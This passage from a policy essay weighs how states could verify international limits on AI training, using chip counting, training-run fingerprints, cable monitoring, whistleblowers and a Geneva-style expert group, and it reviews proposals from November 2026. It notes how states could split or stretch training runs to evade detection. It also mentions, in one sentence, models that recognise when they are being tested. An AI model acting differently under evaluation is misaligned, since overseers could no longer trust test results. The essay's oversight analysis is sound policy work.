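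A state could also evade detection in ways that resemble decoupling. It could split a run of 10^27 operations among ten sites of 45 megawatts each, though the links between them would slow the work. It could also use a quarter of the chips by training for a year instead of 90 days. Newer chips do more work per watt, and better training methods reduce the computing needed. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing required for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a model that took 10^26 operations would take an eighth as many two years later, or about 4,000 of these chips. A fixed treaty limit on computing would therefore soon permit models as capable as those it was meant to prevent.

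Power use cannot reveal what a data centre is doing, just as a seismogram cannot show that an explosion was nuclear. The same chips can train a new model or answer questions for millions of users. For proof, inspectors would need to look more closely, and there are several ways to do so:

- **Counting chips.** A few companies make nearly all the advanced chips, so inspectors could record each one at the factory and later check that it is where its owner says. Chips that companies sold before the count began, or that smugglers moved, would be missing.
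- **Checking training runs.** Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that chips should occasionally record a fingerprint of the model's weights. The developer would later show inspectors the data and code, and they would repeat parts of the training to see whether they got the same result. This requires tamper-proof chips and a way to keep the data confidential.
- **Watching the connections.** In training, thousands of chips constantly exchange large amounts of data, which most other work does not require. Devices on the cables could look for this pattern, but someone has to install them and keep the host from interfering.
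- **Relying on people.** Interviews and protected ways for staff to report violations could expose a hidden project, as *Izvestiya* exposed the Soviet explosion of 1979. They work less well in a country where reporting is dangerous.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to verify rules on large-scale AI, based on chips, attached devices and staff. They think states could eventually combine them, but many of the devices do not yet exist, or nobody has seriously tried to defeat them. If each method had an even chance of catching a violation, and their failures were unrelated, a violation would have a 1 in 64 chance of escaping all six. The real chance would be higher, because a government that controls the building, the staff and the cables could probably defeat several methods at once.

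Nearly all of these checks take place inside the other country's buildings, which makes AI verification more like CORRTEX, the American method that needed instruments at the Soviet test site, than like the Norwegian arrays. Rules on how a model behaves would be even harder to check, because inspectors would also have to deal with models that recognise when they are being tested.

Some small states have an advantage unrelated to testing models. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and two South Korean companies make much of the memory used in AI systems. Their governments could help count chips in a way that few others could. Southern Norway had a similar advantage because its rock made it a good place to record Soviet tests. Such an advantage gives a country a reason to be included, but it would still need experts to design the verification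 system.

### The case for a standing expert group

Governments could create a group of AI verification experts on the Geneva model. They would appoint its members, and the group would have a technical mandate and decide by consensus. The best argument for such a group is that it could develop verification methods before negotiations begin. Negotiators finished the test-ban treaty in under three years partly because the seismic network was already running. If an AI disaster or a change of government made the United States and China want an agreement now, they would have to work out how to verify it while they negotiated.

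The group would also include China, which is not in the institutes' network. Soviet and American seismologists worked together for years while their governments disagreed on most other issues, and each side learned what the other's instruments could do. The United Nations' scientific panel on AI assesses evidence but does not build or test equipment.

Small states could provide the officers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri see the British institute as an "honest broker", because neither AI superpower created it, and mention verification as a subject in which Britain might invest. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, Burnham made the same case for the country as a whole in September. Britain's claim is doubtful because the country is a close American ally, and OpenAI and Anthropic have promised its new laboratory for AI and biosecurity up to £200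 million in free use of their models. Norway was also an American ally and received American money, but its scientists gained trust by opening their records to everyone, which the British institute cannot yet do. Singapore, which has led joint tests and is on good terms with both Washington and Beijing, might be a better choice for chairman.

### The case against

The Geneva group's pace would be far too slow for AI. The group produced its first design after two years and held its first worldwide trial after eight, and the treaty came after twenty. A plan for monitoring chips could be out of date before every delegation agreed on the wording. A consensus rule would also let a government that disliked the subject delay work on it, as the Soviet Union delayed the exchange of waveforms.

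The subject is also more dangerous to discuss. A foreign scientist can learn little about how to build a bomb from seismic records, but a frank discussion of how to defeat a monitoring device, or of what a model can do in a cyberattack, could give an opponent useful information. If the experts could not speak frankly, their report would be vague.

Companies hold most of the knowledge about AI, whereas government institutes employed the seismologists who worked on test-ban verification. Public bodies can attract good people, as the British institute has done, but they pay less than companies. A group designing a verification system might need company engineers to make it work, but if it includes many of them, they might design one that suits their employers.

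Governments could also use the group as an excuse to wait. The Nigerian delegate Akporode Clark complained in 1976 of endless scientific studies, and no complete test ban followed for another twenty years. Expert groups are inexpensive and uncontroversial, so they appeal to governments that would rather not accept any limits.

The objections about speed and secrecy are good reasons to keep the mandate narrow. The experts could leave the behaviour of models to the institutes' network and work only on chips, power and training runs, which have physical quantities to measure. They could also hold a trial early. One country could run a declared training job in a real data centre while a second team tried to hide another, and the rest could see which methods found the hidden job. The seismologists learned more from their flawed 1984 test than they would have from another report. The AI trial would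 need only a few willing hosts and an open-weight model, which nobody would have to keep secret.

### The proposals of November 2026

Three recent initiatives could give such a group a home, but none has yet set one up.

On 23 November, António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, called on countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. The United Nations includes both the United States and China, so it is the natural body to set up an expert group. A year is enough time to agree on principles, but probably not to find out whether anyone can check compliance with them.

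The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, of 9 November, has fewer supporters. According to The Next Web, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and the sharing of warnings about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The companies' promise could help institutes in the signing countries get access, though "where appropriate" leaves the companies free to refuse.

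Britain wants to use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to agree a Manchester Compact. Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four aims:

- people can control AI systems, notice when they go wrong and step in;
- developers tell governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly;
- independent experts can check how developers manage the risks;
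- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

The third aim would help the institutes most, since it could replace a favour from companies with an international commitment. The British institute is to publish details of proposed international standards before the Miami meeting of the G20, to which the United States and China both belong. Burnham has offered the institute's expertise to other countries, and it has already agreed to work with Germany and with Australia's institute. The proposed standards are the closest parallel to Sweden's 1976 paper, in which a government without the most powerful technology presented a technical plan to those that had it.

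Sweden asked the nuclear powers only to let their experts study a system, and promised that taking part would commit them to nothing. Countries joining the Manchester Compact would have to agree to much more at the start. If the United States or China will not accept independent checks in 2027, Britain could still propose a study of how such checks might work. It would not have to wait for every country to join. The Soviet Union sent no experts to the Geneva group's first session but later ran a data centre in the first two worldwide trials.
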